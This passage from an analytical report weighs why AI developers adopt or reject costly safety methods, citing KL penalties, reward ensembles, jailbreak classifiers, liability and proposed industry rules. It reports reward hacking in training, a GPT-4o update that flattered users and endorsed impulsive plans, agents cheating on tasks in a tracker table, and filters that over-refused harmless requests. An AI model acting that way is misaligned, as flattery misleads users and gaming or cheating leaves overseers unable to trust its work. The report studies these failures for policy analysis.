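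Subsidies can fail for similar reasons. In a related model by Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author, companies divide their spending between safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports that subsidizing the more safety-conscious companies does not reliably improve safety unless those companies differ a good deal from their competitors.

### What developers have adopted

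Published training recipes show that developers accept some limits on optimization. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reports a KL penalty of 0.02, and *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) reports 0.01 for Meta's smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training used the safety score whenever it fell below 0.15 or the prompt came from a set chosen to provoke unsafe answers, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Like the reward that Dineen and colleagues used, this rule combines agreed criteria and does not hedge between rival objectives.

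Production systems seem to use ensembles mainly in a form that needs little extra compute. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Google, lists weight-averaged reward models among its training methods. Averaging the weights of several reward models produces a single model, so training needs only one score for each response. The developer gets some of the benefit of averaging but can no longer measure disagreement between the models, which is needed both for taking the minimum score and for penalizing variance.

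In its *Magistral* report (2025), the French developer Mistral gave a rare public reason for dropping a safeguard, the KL penalty, when training a reasoning model. The model moved far from its starting point regardless of the penalty, and Mistral did not think calculating it was worth the computation needed to run a second copy of the model. The decision is consistent with the adoption rule, since programs checked most of the answers, which made a serious error in the reward less likely. But Mistral did not publish how much computation it saved, so a threshold cannot be inferred from the decision.

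DeepSeek limited how long it used a learned reward when training its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to its report, the final stage had 1,700 training steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers described an even simpler fix that adds only a line or so of text to a prompt. They told a model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable in that setting, which made it much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic said it had begun using the technique to train Claude.

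These choices suggest that developers adopt methods that need little extra computation, but they are weak evidence about the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish the penalty strengths or reward models behind their current products, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company rejected a full ensemble because it needed too much computation, found that it did not help, or uses one without saying so.

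### A poor proxy that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

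Offline tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery, and the company released the update. It later promised to block launches over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

In the adoption rule's terms, OpenAI bore a large share of the harm because users noticed the fault within days and complained publicly. The company had to reverse a product launch and repair its reputation, though it published no estimate of the lost revenue. OpenAI might never have lost anything from milder flattery, since users in the trial had liked the update. The developer's share therefore depends on whether customers notice a fault and dislike it. A company that estimates its share from visible failures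 will overestimate it for errors that please users.

Combining the main reward and the user ratings cautiously might have kept flattery down, but so might a good test for flattery. OpenAI has not published an experiment that compares the two, so the episode doesn't show that hedging would have been worthwhile.

### A safeguard that became cheap enough to deploy

The clearest published case of falling overhead concerns defenses against jailbreaks, so it is better evidence of how much overhead developers will accept for safeguards than of what happens when a system hedges between possible objectives. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block requests for dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons. The prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but it refused too many harmless requests and took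 too much computation to run.

The researchers reworked the filters before any general release. The new version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic deployed filters of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In January 2026, it described a redesigned system that added about 1% to computation and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

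If serving the model takes half of its revenue, an overhead of 23.7% takes another 12 cents of each dollar, and an overhead of 1% takes half a cent. Anthropic evidently considered the prototype too expensive and a later version acceptable. The threshold between them is unknown because refusals and computation both fell, and the company did not publish how much computation the filters added in May 2025. Its safety policy also called for stronger protection for models that might help people build such weapons, so it was not only weighing the overhead against expected savings.

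### What customers accept

Customers could raise the developer's share by refusing to buy models that behave badly. Gray Swan, a security company, published test results in December 2026 that suggest they don't do this consistently. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
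| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

All five models are on sale, and the highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. One of the most capable models has the lowest rate, so a developer can keep cheating low without selling a weak model.

The tracker does not isolate the effect of robust training. The models differ in size, training data and reward functions, among other things, and none has a published version without its safeguards. Even two models from Google differ by more than 50 percentage points. Customers may also not have known these rates when they chose a model. Sales in the months after the rates were published would be better evidence, especially sales to customers who use agents for work that nobody checks.

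### Comparing the remedies

The example with a rival allows a comparison of the main ways to get a robust method adopted. Without any remedy, the developer would save 2 and pay 6:

| Remedy | Expected saving | Private cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method and the customer losses shrink to 30% | 2 | 1.8 | The developer adopts alone |
| Liability raises the developer's share to 70% | 3.5 | 6 | It does not adopt |
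| A common rule binds both companies, share 40% | 2 | 3 | It must comply, but would oppose the rule |
| A common rule binds both companies, share 70% | 3.5 | 3 | It complies and would support the rule |

Methods with a smaller loss need no agreement between competitors. In this example, though, the loss has to fall to a third of its original size, whereas two-thirds would be enough without the rival. Some methods are already becoming easier to apply. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI systems by adding them only during the last 10% of base-model training. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing model without restarting its training.

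Liability works only if someone can trace the harm to the developer. A court can assign the loss when an assistant deletes a customer's files, but it would struggle with a model that gives slightly flattering advice to millions of people. Unlike liability, customer demand can both raise the developer's share and lower the private cost, because buyers who value protection don't leave for the rival. These buyers would need reliable information about differences between models, which public test results could provide.

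A rule that binds every developer stops the rival from taking customers, but it also applies where the method loses more than it saves. If $p$ were 0.01 in the example, society would save 1 and lose 3. In such cases, a rule that requires developers to measure and publish the risk and the performance loss would do less damage than one that prescribes a training method.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed common rules for leading AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. At 14 index points a year, that wait equals 2.3 to 3.5 points of progress, more than the 1.9-point loss in the earlier example. At 27 points a year, it equals 4.4 to 6.6 points. These figures probably overstate the effect, because companies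 could keep working with older models during the wait.

A company that adopted such a wait alone would lose a lot of ground to its competitors. If a law made all of its main competitors wait too, it would lose little. Companies the law didn't cover could still catch up, so the benefit depends on how many serious rivals the law covers.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The objection has some force, because compliance often has a fixed cost. An assessment that costs $20 million is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Exempting small developers would reduce this problem, but it would also exempt any small developer with a dangerous model.

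Amodei's motives can't be inferred from his support for the rules, because a company might ask for common rules either if it bore most of the harm but couldn't afford to act alone, or if it wanted to burden its competitors. The details of a bill are better evidence of motive than who sponsors it. A rule designed to keep out competitors would probably have high fixed costs and few exemptions, while one designed to solve the adoption problem would burden the largest developers most.

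### Whether a small tax is enough

Many researchers work on lowering the alignment tax because they expect developers to adopt safe methods once the tax is small. The InstructGPT paper made this argument in 2022, and Anthropic's filters and Google's averaged reward models are consistent with it. If the tax is close to zero, even a developer that bears only a small share of the harm from unsafe methods has reason to accept it. Rules that apply to all developers are also easier to pass when compliance requires little money and barely reduces performance.

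The opposing view is that the performance cost is only one obstacle to adoption. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that the loss of usefulness is an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but perhaps doesn't explain most of it. A company may ignore a method that barely reduces performance because its staff doubt that the problem exists, no team is responsible for it, or using the method would mean admitting a fault. Even if developers adopt the method, they may then take more risk elsewhere (risk compensation).

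The two views answer different questions, because a small tax makes a developer much more likely to use a method but doesn't guarantee that the developer's systems will become safer overall. For robust training, the more optimistic view also assumes that the method protects against the errors that matter, including those that all the reward models share.

There is almost no evidence on how large a performance loss has to be before developers reject a robust method. Nobody appears to have published a set of cases in which developers measured the performance loss of several robust methods and recorded which ones they adopted. The public record consists mostly of methods that developers adopted, so it includes few of the losses they found too large. Mistral's explanation is an exception, but it doesn't give a figure.

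Companies could supply this evidence without revealing much about their training. For each method they consider, they could record the expected harm avoided, the loss in performance, the extra computation and whether they adopted it, then give the records to an outside evaluator who publishes only the totals. If developers had adopted nine of ten methods with overhead below 2% but only one of ten with overhead above 10%, researchers would know roughly how low a robust method's overhead has to be for developers to adopt it. If adoption hardly varied with overhead, further work on reducing overhead would do less good than changes to liability or regulation.
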